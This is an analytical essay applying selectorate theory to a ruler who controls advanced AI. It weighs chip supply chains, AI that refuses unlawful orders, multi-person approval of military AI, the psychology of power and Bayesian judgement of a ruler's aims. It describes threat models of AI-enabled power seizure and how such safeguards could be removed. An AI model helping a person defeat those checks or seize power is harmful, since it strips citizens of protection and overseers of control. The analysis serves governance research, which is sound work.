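The condition does not include how capable the AI is. Greater capability weakens people's position only if it makes the controller more independent of them, or if output grows so much that the damage they can do becomes a small part of it. A strike that costs $1 billion would be a disaster for a controller with an output of $5 billion, but only a nuisance if that output were $500 billion.

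A "yes" in the table means only that a good bargain is possible. A controller that bargains hard enough could pay people just enough to keep them working, which may leave them worse off than before AI even if the controller depends on them completely.

People's bargaining power also depends on whether others can replace them. If several identical groups can supply what the controller needs, they compete until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Suppose a data centre can't run without 100 technicians, and 10,000 people are qualified. Any 100 of them can demand very little, though a union of all 10,000 could demand a great deal. Selectorate theory has a similar result, in which a ruler can give less to supporters who are easy to replace.

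Mohseni then works out an example in which a small elite controls what AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. Even if nobody cares about the elite's welfare, it stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. The rest of the population needs others to care a lot about its welfare much earlier. This result assumes that the rest also have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, which is plausible if they can replace one another and the elite can't be replaced.

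With advanced AI, a ruler might come to need only the people who keep the chips running, perhaps fifty of them. Selectorate theory would predict generous private rewards for those fifty and few public goods. A measure of the ruler's total dependence on people would miss this, because the total could stay high even if the ruler no longer needed most people.

The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that as AI becomes more capable it also becomes more independent of people, harder to hurt, better able to hurt them and stronger in bargaining. But dependence on people might not end if new tasks that only people can do kept appearing. The model also does not specify what a controller wants. Mohseni accepts that a controller might leave other people alone if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But it could also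 harm them without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. The section "What a ruler who needs no one would do" discusses that question.

### Chips, foreign rivals and other companies

The chip supply is the clearest example of something a ruler could not soon replace. Nvidia designs many of the most advanced AI chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML builds the machines TSMC needs in the Netherlands. No single government rules all three places. A president who wanted to govern with AI would need these companies to keep supplying chips and their engineers to keep coming to work.

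As with the mechanics, a refusal would take effect slowly, because chips already in a data centre keep running after deliveries stop. The suppliers would also be bargaining for themselves. Taiwan might demand military protection in return for chips, which would not help an American whose president had cancelled an election. Chip-makers could protect other people's rights only if they made that a condition of supply.

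Foreign rivals may restrain a ruler, but they also give it a reason to automate. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that states will hand over more of their defence and administration to AI because they fear falling behind. War used to give ordinary people some leverage, because a government that needed a large army also needed its soldiers and their families to support the war. A government that fought with machines would still fear its rivals, but it would have less reason to win over its own people.

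Several companies with equally good AI could check one another, and could check a government that relied on just one of them. Carvalho considers a world in which the most advanced AI is cheap to develop and run. This seemed more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In such a world, small organisations and even individuals could run the most advanced AI on their own computers, every country could have its own, and no company could coerce anyone by cutting off access.

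Carvalho doubts this would last. The best systems may still need enormous computing power, and a government might restrict AI that could design weapons. Cheap AI would also leave other inequalities in place, since a citizen with the same model as the army still wouldn't have the army's drones.

If powerful AI did spread widely, the danger might be too little government. Bullock and colleagues use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a *narrow corridor* between a state that dominates everyone and one too weak to govern. AI could push a country out of this corridor on either side. If companies and private groups adopted AI faster than the state did, they could ignore laws the state could no longer enforce. A president would then be less able to dominate the country, but each company or militia leader would also be a ruler, and might need few people.

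States can still control AI companies. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the US government in 2026 ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled the models for every customer. The leaders of an AI company therefore depend heavily on their government, as well as on their staff (see "What a company's record shows about its leaders").

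The same episode shows that a foreign ruler who governs with American AI instead of the country's own people would become dependent on the US government. If a prime minister had replaced 10,000 officials with one of those models, an order from Washington would have shut down the whole civil service in an afternoon, far faster than the officials could all have resigned.

### AI that declines unlawful orders

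Developers could also build AI to refuse some orders. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and decline to help with a coup, and that developers write these rules into the documents describing how their systems should behave. The aim is to keep the restraint that soldiers and officials now provide, even after machines have taken over their work.

An AI could in some ways be more reliable than a person at refusing unlawful orders, because nobody can bribe it with a house or threaten its children. But copies of one AI system don't decide separately as people do, so whether any of them refuse depends on getting one design right. Suppose each soldier has a 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order and decides independently. Out of 1,000 soldiers, about 100 will refuse, which may be enough to make the ruler's plan fail. If 1,000 copies of one AI system have the same 10% chance but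 all decide alike, there is a 90% chance that none will refuse.

That design is difficult because the law is often unclear when it matters most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each accuse the other of acting illegally. An AI that always sided with the president would be useless as a check, and one that refused every disputed order could leave a country undefended. Forethought acknowledges that leaders also have legitimate reasons to want obedience, because a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces. It noted in 2025 that all military AI systems were designed to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for staying within the law.

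If a ruler needed an AI's cooperation to stay in power, and the AI might refuse, the AI might count as a member of the winning coalition. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some advanced AI systems are already more than instruments and should be treated as centres of power in their own right. That view partly fits the definition of a coalition member, whose support the ruler must have.

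In other respects, an AI that simply follows the law is unlike a coalition member. Coalition members in selectorate theory have a say in who rules, want rewards, and will leave for a rival who offers more. The AI does none of these things, so the ruler doesn't need to win its support with hospitals or government posts. It can restrain the ruler without being part of the coalition. An AI with its own interests that could choose between rival rulers would be closer to a coalition member, but it would fall outside the assumption that AI does what its operators intend.

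Whether an AI could restrain a president depends on who can change its rules. If he could rewrite them alone, it would restrain him only for as long as he wished. If changing them took the agreement of the developer, a court and the legislature, he would depend on those people, and they would restrain him through the AI. Mohseni makes a similar point about law in general. Laws that still bind a powerful party after other people have lost their leverage need an enforcer, and it then matters what the enforcer cares about.

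An AI that refuses some of a ruler's orders can keep the ruler dependent on other people. But it can't replace those people entirely, because someone the ruler can't dismiss or overrule has to decide what the AI will refuse.

### Keeping a ruler dependent by design

Most of the dependence described so far arose by accident. Armies needed infantry to fight, and this happened to give soldiers a veto over coups. As machines take over the work, people may have to create such checks deliberately.

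The simplest arrangement is to require several people to approve any major use of force. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI should pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to block them. No one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose a system needs three approvals, and each approver has a 20% chance of agreeing to an unlawful order. If they decide independently, all three will agree 0.8% of the time. If all three owe their jobs to the president and do as he says, they may agree far more often, and the extra approvals add little protection.

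Selectorate theory also suggests that three approvers would be easy to buy, because they are a very small coalition and a ruler with a large budget could make each of them rich. If the ruler can also choose their replacements from a long list of candidates, their loyalty will be cheap. Approval works better if the approvers hold secure posts that the ruler did not give them, or if there are too many of them to buy. Several hundred legislators are harder to buy than three generals, and they answer to voters who can remove them. Requiring the legislators' approval would link control of the machines back to the large coalition that elections create.

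Other arrangements protect against dependence on a single supplier or office. Forethought recommends that governments obtain military AI from several independent developers, let outside auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties, and share advanced capabilities with legislatures and oversight bodies as well as presidents. The legislature needs AI that can find flaws in the executive's legal arguments if the executive has AI that can find a legal justification for almost anything. A country could also keep people in jobs such as counting votes, guarding the capital or authorising arrests, even when machines could do them more cheaply.

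Requiring three approvals takes longer than requiring one, which matters if missiles are on their way, and using several suppliers costs more than using one. Leaders will therefore have good arguments for exceptions, especially in a war. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but points out that the leader could not change some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract with an AI developer. It also expects many leaders to be opportunists who would not plan a coup for years but might take power if it were easy. A safeguard that a determined plotter could defeat might still stop such a leader.

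Timing may matter more than the exact design. In Mohseni's model, a controller whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so people who can still halt the change may prefer to do so, even when both sides would gain from going ahead. A promise the controller could not later break would solve this. People can get such a promise most easily while the controller still needs them, as the dockworkers did. If a parliament waits until the army is automated to ask for a veto over it, the president will no longer have much reason to agree.

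## What a ruler who needs no one would do

An independent court, a union of technicians or an AI that refuses unlawful orders would each keep a ruler dependent on somebody. This section considers a country that has none of these, where one person directs AI that does all the work. As the previous section explained, it is uncertain whether anyone could gain that much control, but the extreme case shows how much of a ruler's conduct selectorate theory can explain.

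### Where the theory runs out

In the simplified model, the ruler's share of revenue rises towards 100% as W/S approaches zero. In the original model, with supporters as patient as in the earlier table, the share rises only to 90%, because a rival could still offer the whole treasury to the few people who would carry out a takeover. The ruler gets the remaining 10% only when there is nobody left for a rival to bribe.

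The selectorate model no longer applies once a ruler needs no supporters, because it assumes that no ruler can govern alone. In the model, a rival also needs W supporters to take power, so if W were zero, anybody could take over at any time. A ruler who controls the AI is safe from this only because the AI obeys no one else, and the model doesn't include that kind of exclusive control.

The model also leaves out most of what a ruler might want. Melnick and colleagues add up three things their ruler values: staying in office, money left over after paying for public and private goods, and the company of people the ruler likes. If the ruler is safe in office whatever happens, money spent on staying there is wasted, so political spending on hospitals and bribes falls to zero. The ruler may still build hospitals because it likes them, but that money would come out of what is left over, and the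 model doesn't cover how the ruler uses that. It also has no term for enjoying other people's suffering. The theory therefore predicts that such a ruler will be free to do as it likes, but doesn't predict that it will be cruel.

In his Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita divided real rulers who had a lot of this freedom into thieves, civic-minded rulers with good ideas and civic-minded rulers with bad ones. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) gives Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire as examples of thieves. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China used their freedom well. Mao Zedong, who led the same party and country as Deng, seems to have wanted to help the poor, but his Great Leap Forward caused enormous hardship.

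Bueno de Mesquita thinks that few autocrats are civic-minded and that most of the civic-minded ones have bad ideas. The data he presented at Harvard fit the idea that autocrats are free to govern differently from one another. Coalition size had no significant effect on a country's average growth, but growth varied much more in countries with small coalitions, especially when the leader changed.

*Political Virtue and Economic Leadership* compares Lee with Marcos, both skilled at gathering power. The Philippines had seemed the more promising country, with a fairly well-educated population and good infrastructure for the time, but Singapore became far richer. Their leadership can't explain the whole gap, since a small port city and a large group of islands have different problems.

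We also can't estimate the odds for a controller of advanced AI from these examples, because all of these rulers fought their way up through politics and still had to keep soldiers and officials loyal. Bueno de Mesquita also writes that leaders with large coalitions "must act as if they are civic minded", and that whether they really are probably doesn't matter. It would matter a great deal, though, if they stopped needing their coalitions.

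### Three controllers and a technician

In the imaginary country described earlier, the government has revenue of $1 billion a year, and a sewer system would cost $20 million and be worth $100 to each of the million residents. AI now does all the work, machines do the policing, and one controller receives the revenue. If the controller needed 500,000 supporters, building the sewers would be the cheapest way to please them, whatever the controller's aims.

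A generous controller builds the sewers because they are worth five times their cost to people she cares about. The main danger is that she will make a mistake. If she wrongly decides that everyone would be happier in new towns, nobody can vote her out, and no official can quietly delay the move. Her generosity also protects no one after her death unless she chooses a generous successor.

An indifferent controller might want only to build telescopes, and would leave people alone until he needed their land for an observatory. If he had enough goodwill to share 0.1% of his revenue among a million other people, each would get $1 a year when his revenue was $1 billion. If AI multiplied his revenue by a thousand, each would get $1,000, and he would still keep 99.9%. If he had no goodwill, they would get nothing however rich he became. With a very rich controller, the difference between no concern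 for others and a little could therefore matter more than the difference between a little and a lot.

A vindictive ruler wants to punish the district that voted against him years ago. When he needed people, imprisoning its residents would have reduced his income tax revenue and might have frightened officers into defecting. Now that he needs no one, he would lose almost nothing by doing it, and his AI can find everyone who ever signed a petition against him.

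All three have the same power, income and safety, so selectorate theory cannot predict which of them will build the sewers.

Suppose the indifferent controller still needs one technician, who could hand the AI to a rival. The theory applies again, with W = 1. If 10,000 people could do the technician's job, the controller has to pay $100,000 a year in the simplified version of the model and about $100 million in the original. If nobody else could do it, the technician can demand the entire $1 billion in both versions and is in effect the ruler. The controller would have a strong reason to train a replacement or get the AI to do the job.

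The other residents gain almost nothing from the technician's position, because one person will not demand $20 million in sewers for a $100 benefit. A technician who cared about the residents might demand the sewers anyway, but then their welfare depends on the technician's aims as well as the controller's. Losing the last essential supporter matters enormously to the technician but changes very little for the other residents, because the ruler's self-interest stopped protecting them much earlier, when the coalition fell below 200,000 and paying supporters cash became cheaper than building sewers.

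### Whether safety would soften a ruler

Dictators do much of their harm to avoid being overthrown. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, survivors took shelter in monasteries and schools. In a talk on *The Dictator's Handbook*, Alastair Smith said that the country's ruler, Than Shwe, had the army drive them back into the flooded areas because people sheltering together could organise against him.

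In the same talk, Bueno de Mesquita argued that Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011 because he had been too good to Libyans. Libya's press had been the least free in the region in 2005 but was the second freest by 2010. Gaddafi had also reduced torture and educated people better than neighbouring countries did. NATO's bombing and other things also contributed to his fall. But if repression protects rulers, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to use it.

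The Effective Altruism Forum essay on a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party applies this reasoning to China. If everyone knew that overthrowing the government was impossible, its leaders might tolerate protest and dissent, and use tiny drones to stop only those who attempted serious violence. The author cautions that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched, and that free speech may be worth little if it can't change anything. The author tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than in China today, but still prefers an American lead in AI, partly because liberal societies seem better at moral progress.

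Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* makes a similar point about anyone who seizes power. People often mistreat others to get something, and a world leader with secure power and plenty of everything would have less to gain by it. The essay's exceptions are sadism and revenge, which would not depend on lacking power or resources.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about whether a ruler who needs no one would want other people around. One argued that conquerors had sometimes been kind because they needed cooperation, and that if Hitler could have replaced anyone with AI, he might have killed nearly everybody. Another replied that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want involves other people. The first commenter answered that a dictator might enjoy other people's fear, or find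 AI better company. Even a ruler who wanted human friends would need only a few hundred, so this desire would do little to protect everyone else.

A study by Melnick and colleagues of 165 countries from 1970 to 2019 offers some evidence on whether rulers become less repressive as they become more secure. Earlier work had found that leaders are less likely to be overthrown the longer they stay in office. In this study, longer-serving leaders allowed less freedom of assembly, restricted the press more and used more torture. The results for assembly and torture held when each leader was compared only with their own earlier years, so they don't simply reflect harsh rulers lasting longer. The effects were fairly small. Freedom of assembly fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation between a leader's first and tenth year, while the difference between a fairly small coalition and a fairly large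 one was 1.2 standard deviations. The Political Terror Scale, a broader measure of state violence, showed no significant change.

These leaders became safer, but none was completely safe. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at $10 billion, and enforcing a ban on public meetings costs $1 million a year. If allowing meetings would create even a 0.1% chance of overthrow each year, the ban is worth $10 million a year to the ruler. It would stop being worthwhile only if that chance fell below 0.01%. AI could make revolt less likely, but it could also make bans cheaper to enforce. If the cost of enforcement fell faster than the risk of revolt, a ruler would have more reason to repress people, until the risk had almost disappeared.

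A completely safe ruler would not have this motive. But censorship also costs a government tax revenue, which is a reason to limit it, and an automated economy could remove that reason. A ruler could then close a newspaper because a cartoon mildly annoyed him. If Than Shwe had been completely safe, he would have had no political reason to drive survivors out of the monasteries or to send them food.

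The argument against relying on a ruler's record therefore applies to bad records too. One ruler may have jailed journalists for fear of a revolt and another for pleasure. Only the first has a reason to stop once revolt is impossible. Cruelty that never helped a ruler stay in power is a worse sign than cruelty that did, because the ruler must have had some other reason for it.

### Who would reach such a position

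The three imagined controllers are not equally likely. Forethought expects people who seize power to be more likely than people in general to have *dark triad* traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* adds sadism to the list and finds such traits in Hitler, Mao and Stalin, all of whom spent huge resources on their own personality cults. Ruthlessness also helps people win the kind of power struggle these men won.

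*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* covers fanatical ideologies as well as malevolent personalities. A fanatic might persecute unbelievers because he thinks it is right, without fearing them or enjoying their pain, so becoming secure in power would not change his mind.

But AI might bring different people to power. Someone who ran the project that first built the decisive system might need less political manoeuvring than Stalin did, less desire to dominate others, and more technical foresight. An elected president might already be in office when the technology arrived. Both would still have had to compete for their jobs, and would still have to be willing to remove whatever checks remained.

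Making takeovers easier would also tempt people who would never have led an ordinary coup. Suppose 1,000 people are in a position to try, and 20 of them are ruthless. When a takeover is difficult, 20% of the ruthless people try and 1% of the others do, so ruthless people make 4 of about 14 attempts, or 29%. When AI makes it easy, half of the ruthless people try and 10% of the others do, so ruthless people make 10 of 108 attempts, or about 9%. A smaller share of those who try are ruthless, but more than twice as many ruthless people try. AI could therefore select better people on average and still increase the danger from the worst ones.

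What a position offers also affects who wants it. *Allure of Power* (2025), an experimental study of what attracts people to power, suggests that if benevolent people care more about recognition than malevolent people do, important posts should involve a lot of contact with the public. In that case, control of an AI that lets its owner ignore the public would probably appeal more to malevolent people than to benevolent ones.

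### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Choosing a controller carefully might still fail if power itself changes people. In the Stanford prison experiment, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to play guards or prisoners. Within days, guards had taken away prisoners' clothes and made them sleep on concrete floors. Zimbardo concluded that a situation can overpower a person's will. But according to an article in the Star Tribune, the students had signed up for a "study of prison life", which may have attracted unusual people. Random assignment made the two groups comparable but couldn't make them typical of people in general.

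In another early experiment, David Kipnis (1972) had 28 business students supervise a simulated task. He told half of them that they had various powers they could use to motivate a subordinate, and almost all of that half used them, according to MacLellan (2013), *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. This is weak evidence because each group had only about 14 people. Also, a supervisor who uses the powers that come with the job is not necessarily corrupt.

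Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested corruption more directly, with real money, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided how much they and their followers would receive, and could choose options that increased their own pay while reducing the group's total. In a first study with 478 participants, leaders were more corrupt when they had more followers and when they had more options. This could be simply because power gave selfish people more opportunities.

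The second study followed 240 participants over time. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. If this holds more widely, both views are partly right, because character affects how leaders act at first and power then changes how they act. The generous controller might then build the sewers in her first year but care less about them by her tenth.

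Other experiments suggest that power mostly frees people to act in character. *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?* measured people's usual tendencies and then gave some of them more power than others. In three experiments, on judging other people, choosing charities and playing an economic game, powerful people followed their own tendencies more closely, but only if nothing had brought an alternative to mind. In one experiment, a word game included words that brought certain qualities to mind, and powerful people then judged others by those qualities, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality*. Such a small prompt is unlikely to change a ruler's deepest aims, and psychologists have failed to reproduce many experiments that use similar prompts. But if the result is sound, a controller's conduct could depend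 partly on which options advisers, or the AI itself, put forward.

*Out of Control!?* reports a laboratory experiment and a field study with similar results. When people's self-control was low, how much they valued being moral affected how helpful they were, but only if they had a lot of power. The idea that self-control runs down with use has replicated poorly, so these studies only modestly support the view that power reveals character.

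*When those who know do share* reports the largest set of experiments here on whether power corrupts. In five experiments with 1,305 people, including two large replications with 323 and 547, power did not make people less willing to share information with their group. However, withholding information is a mild form of selfishness, and most of the participants took part online.

Researchers may also have been measuring different things. These experiments try to produce the feelings people have while gaining or losing power, but *Redefining power in social psychology*, which introduces a collection of recent research, notes that the field lacked a validated measure of those feelings. One paper in the collection develops such a scale.

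No laboratory can give participants the kind of power a controller would have, because they hold power only briefly and the experimenter can stop the session. Being watched can also affect how they behave. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, showed 140 people either a film meant to arouse a desire for power or a nature documentary, then asked them to divide money with a girl in need. The film's effect on their generosity depended on whether the experimenter recorded the gift or they sealed it in an envelope. People who want power have a reason to look generous while others can help them get it, but a controller who already had power would not need to impress anyone.

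## What past conduct can reveal about a ruler's aims

The behavior of a ruler who no longer needs anyone's support depends on its aims, but people can judge those aims only from what it did while it still needed supporters. That evidence is weak if needing supporters made kind and selfish rulers act alike.

### Choosing good rulers and restraining bad ones

James Fearon's chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) distinguishes between using elections to select politicians who would act well anyway and using them to sanction poor performance, so that politicians behave well for fear of losing office. Fearon calls a politician accountable to voters if people understand that he should act for them and they have the power to reward or punish him. Nobody would have that power over a controller who needed no one, so people would have to rely on having selected well.

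Punishing bad conduct and selecting a good ruler can conflict, because voters who care only about the future will choose whoever they expect to do better next, even if that leaves poor performance unpunished. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, point out that the conflict disappears if some politicians work hard only under pressure. Bad performance then suggests a bad politician, so voters who remove him are both punishing and selecting.

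In *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, Przeworski, Stokes and Manin (1999) consider politicians who can't be re-elected. Voters must guess which candidate shares their aims and will resist the "corrupting sway of office". A known term limit can also weaken restraint long before the last term. If voters expect a politician to misbehave in his last term, they won't elect him to it. He then gains nothing by behaving well in the term before it, so they won't elect him to that one either, and so on back to the first.

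That reasoning assumes that every politician would misbehave if free to do so. If some would still behave well, voters will re-elect anyone who seems likely to be one of them, so selfish politicians have a reason to imitate them by building a good record.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 30% of possible rulers are caring and 70% are self-interested. When rulers depend on other people, caring ones behave well in 95% of periods and self-interested ones in 90%. Without that dependence, the figures are 90% and 10%.

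Bayes' rule gives the effect of each piece of evidence:

new odds that the ruler is caring = old odds × (chance a caring ruler would act this way / chance a self-interested ruler would).

The odds that the ruler is caring start at 30 to 70. One period of good conduct toward people the ruler needed multiplies those odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability from 30% to 31%. Ten independent periods of this kind multiply the odds by about 1.72 and raise the probability from 30% to 42%. One good act toward people the ruler did not need multiplies the odds by 90/10, or 9, and raises the probability from 30% to 79%.

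If p is the probability that the ruler is caring, the chance of good conduct without dependence is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

| What people have seen | Probability that the ruler is caring | Chance of good conduct if dependence continues | Chance of good conduct if it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 91.5% | 34.0% |
| One good period under dependence | 31.1% | 91.6% | 34.9% |
| Ten good periods under dependence | 42.4% | 92.1% | 43.9% |
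| One good act toward people the ruler did not need | 79.4% | 94.0% | 73.5% |
| One bad period under dependence | 17.6% | 90.9% | 24.1% |

Ten good periods under dependence are some evidence that the ruler is caring, but good conduct without dependence remains less likely than not. It would take about 41 such periods to match the single good act toward people the ruler did not need. One bad period under dependence halves the odds that the ruler is caring, and it takes about 13 good ones to offset it. This supports Thane Ruthenis's practice of giving more weight to a record of straining against restraints than to a record of respecting them.

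### If restraints are weaker

The result depends heavily on the assumption that self-interested rulers behave well 90% of the time while they depend on others. Aruoba and colleagues estimated a comparable figure for American governors who could serve two terms, using approval ratings from 93 spells in office. They concluded that 52% of governors work hard whether or not they can be re-elected, and that only 27% of the others work hard in their first term to win a second.

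If the 90% in the example were 27% and nothing else changed, one good period would multiply the odds that the ruler is caring by 3.5. The probability that the ruler is caring would rise from 30% to 60%, and the forecast of good conduct without dependence would rise to 58%. People who disagree about whether to trust a record may therefore disagree about how well voters, colleagues and courts have restrained the ruler, because a good record is good evidence of caring when restraint was weak.

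Aruoba and colleagues also used their model to estimate the effects of stronger and weaker restraint. They estimated that good governors make up 52% of first terms and 60% of second terms, because voters re-elect good governors more often than bad ones. If no bad governor had imitated the good ones, the second-term share would have been 63%. If all of them had, it would have stayed at 52%, because voters would have learned nothing from the first term. Voters would still have been 6.8% better off, on the model's measure of welfare, if every bad governor had imitated the good ones. Strong restraint therefore benefits people while it lasts, but they learn less about whom they have elected.

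The 27% estimate is a share of governors, but the example treats it as a share of periods. If the same 27% of self-interested rulers behave well every year, a long good record rules out only the other 73%. Even if caring rulers never misbehaved, an endless good record could then raise the probability that a ruler is caring only to 61%.

The original figures have the same weakness. Suppose 95% of caring rulers and 90% of self-interested ones always behave well while they depend on others, and the rest never do. Ten good periods are then no more informative than one, and the estimate stays at 31% instead of rising to 42%, as it would if the periods were independent. Real records probably fall between these two cases. For example, if a president left newspapers alone for ten years because he feared the same supreme court, those years are not ten independent pieces of evidence about his aims.

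### Forecasts that fail when the rules change

After ten good periods, the ruler in the example has a 92% chance of behaving well in the next one if dependence continues, and a 44% chance if it ends. Someone who had predicted good conduct each period would have been right all ten times and still had no warning of that drop.

The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic forecasts in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters' models included a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed that this conclusion could be wrong even if the pattern in the data was real. In his model, producers see the prices of their own goods before they know what has happened to prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, a baker mistakes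 part of the rise for extra demand for bread and bakes more. If the government keeps inflation high, bakers come to expect it and go back to baking the usual amount. The old data showed how bakers reacted to unexpected inflation, so it couldn't be used to predict how they would react to a policy they knew about.

Lucas concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy, because people's decisions change with the policy. He proposed modelling how behaviour varies with the rules. For rulers, this means assuming that their aims stay the same and working out what someone with those aims would do under each set of rules. Aruoba and colleagues took this approach with governors. They used data on two-term governors to predict an average approval rating of 54.0% for governors allowed only one term, and the actual average for 30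 such governors was 55.3%. The close match is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a governor who can't run again still needs a legislature, a staff and the courts. The section "Rulers and officials whose dependence changed" covers other cases in which the rules changed.

Lucas's argument also applies to using records to choose a controller. Suppose a country announced that it would entrust its most powerful AI to the candidate with the best record. Self-interested candidates would then have a much stronger reason to behave well. If they behaved well in 95% of periods instead of 90%, they would match caring candidates, and the estimate would stay at 30% however many good periods were observed. Conduct from before anyone expected such a choice is therefore better evidence than conduct afterward.

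### Conduct that is harder to fake

By Bayes' rule, good conduct is strong evidence of good aims only if a self-interested ruler would have been much less likely to behave that way. Examples might include good conduct that required a sacrifice, was done in secret, helped people with no leverage over the ruler, or limited the ruler's own future power.

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) attributes good deeds to a mixture of three motives: wanting to do good, wanting a reward and wanting to look good. Observers have to guess the mixture, and a reward or a threatened punishment makes any good deed less convincing. A sacrifice is evidence of good motives only if it exceeds what a selfish ruler could expect to gain from it, so the same sacrifice is weaker evidence when the ruler has more to gain. Suppose a politician values control of advanced AI at $10 billion, and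 a reputation for generosity would raise his chance of getting it by five percentage points. That reputation is worth $500 million to him, so it would make sense for him to give $100 million to hospitals to earn it, even if he cared nothing for the patients.

**Unobserved conduct**

Bénabou and Tirole report that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1% of donations, and that people admire them most. They also report that when Switzerland introduced postal voting, voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communities, apparently because some people had been voting to be seen.

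What a ruler did when it expected nobody to find out can reveal its aims. Historians may learn of this from secret orders or the minutes of closed meetings, but such evidence usually arrives late, and a ruler can leak its own good deeds. Even private kindness may depend on having to see how one's decisions affect others. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, many seemingly generous people chose not to learn how their decisions would affect others, and then decided selfishly. A controller could easily avoid learning what had happened to people it moved off their land. Ordering honest prison inspections when nobody is asking for them is therefore better evidence of a ruler's concern for others than kindness to a prisoner it happened to meet.

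Treating people without leverage well raised the estimate to 79% because a self-interested ruler had so little reason to do it. But prisoners have relatives who vote, and a foreign government may reward a country for taking in refugees. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ruler had a hidden reason like these, in which case the figures for dependence apply. The act then raises the estimate only to 44% and the forecast to 45%, which is hardly better than ten ordinary good periods.

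The example also treats caring as a single trait. A ruler may love its own people and despise foreigners, so cruelty to foreigners doesn't prove that the ruler would treat citizens badly. "How democracies have treated people they do not depend on" discusses the evidence.

A ruler can give other people the power to stop it before anyone forces it to do so. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon describes two ways for leaders to convince other states that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning, or sink costs by spending money at once, as when they mobilise troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, relates tying hands to commitment, which changes what a state will do later, and sinking costs to signalling, which reveals what it wants.

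A limit on a ruler's power could restrain the ruler later and help reveal its aims now. A selfish ruler would give up more by accepting the limit, since a caring one never meant to do most of what it forbids. But the limit works only while someone can enforce it. A ruler gives up almost nothing by making a public promise if voters are its only enforcers and the ruler expects to stop needing them within five years.

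Whether the ruler accepts a veto it could not take back, such as a court's power to shut down the AI, would be much better evidence. If 60% of caring rulers would accept one and only 10% of self-interested rulers would, acceptance raises the probability that the ruler is caring from 30% to 72%. Refusal lowers it to 16%, though some caring rulers would refuse for good reasons, such as fear of a slow response to an attack. The section "What a company's record shows about its leaders" covers AI companies' commitments.

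### Selection, habit and changes of staff

The starting figure of 30% may be too low, because elections and long careers may have removed many selfish candidates. If 60% of the people who reach high office are caring, the forecast without dependence is 58% before anyone looks at a ruler's record and 68% after ten good periods. Raising the starting figure to 60% improves the forecast more than ten good periods did in the original example.

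However, elections may select good politicians most reliably where they do least to restrain bad ones. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who can keep or replace a politician after every period. Good politicians always work hard, while opportunists like holding office but dislike the work. If opportunists dislike the work enough, or voters can't judge performance well, opportunists shirk so often that voters eventually replace every one they elect and keep a good politician permanently. If opportunists are easy to motivate, they may work hard throughout and never be identified. A ruler's aims may therefore be hardest to judge in countries where politicians behave best. The model also gives no timescale for replacing the opportunists, which could take until long after advanced AI arrives.

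Treating a ruler's record and re-election as separate evidence can count the same facts twice. If voters re-elected a president because of ten good years, someone who has already taken those years into account learns nothing more from the election. Selection adds information when the selectors know something that outsiders don't, as colleagues of 20 years might, though colleagues may prefer a leader who will look after them.

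In the example, a self-interested ruler has a 10% chance of behaving well when it does not depend on others. Suppose habit raises that chance to 50%. After ten good periods, the forecast is then 67% instead of 44%. But if habit also explains kindness to people without leverage, that kindness is weaker evidence of the ruler's aims, and one such act raises the probability that the ruler cares only to 44%, instead of 79%.

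Habits may also fade. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly to new conditions in most cases, though he noted that some changes, such as a temporary tax, alter behaviour at once. If habit lost a tenth of its effect each year, the forecast would fall from 67% to 52% after ten years. A controller's good conduct in its first year would then be weak evidence of how it would behave in its tenth.

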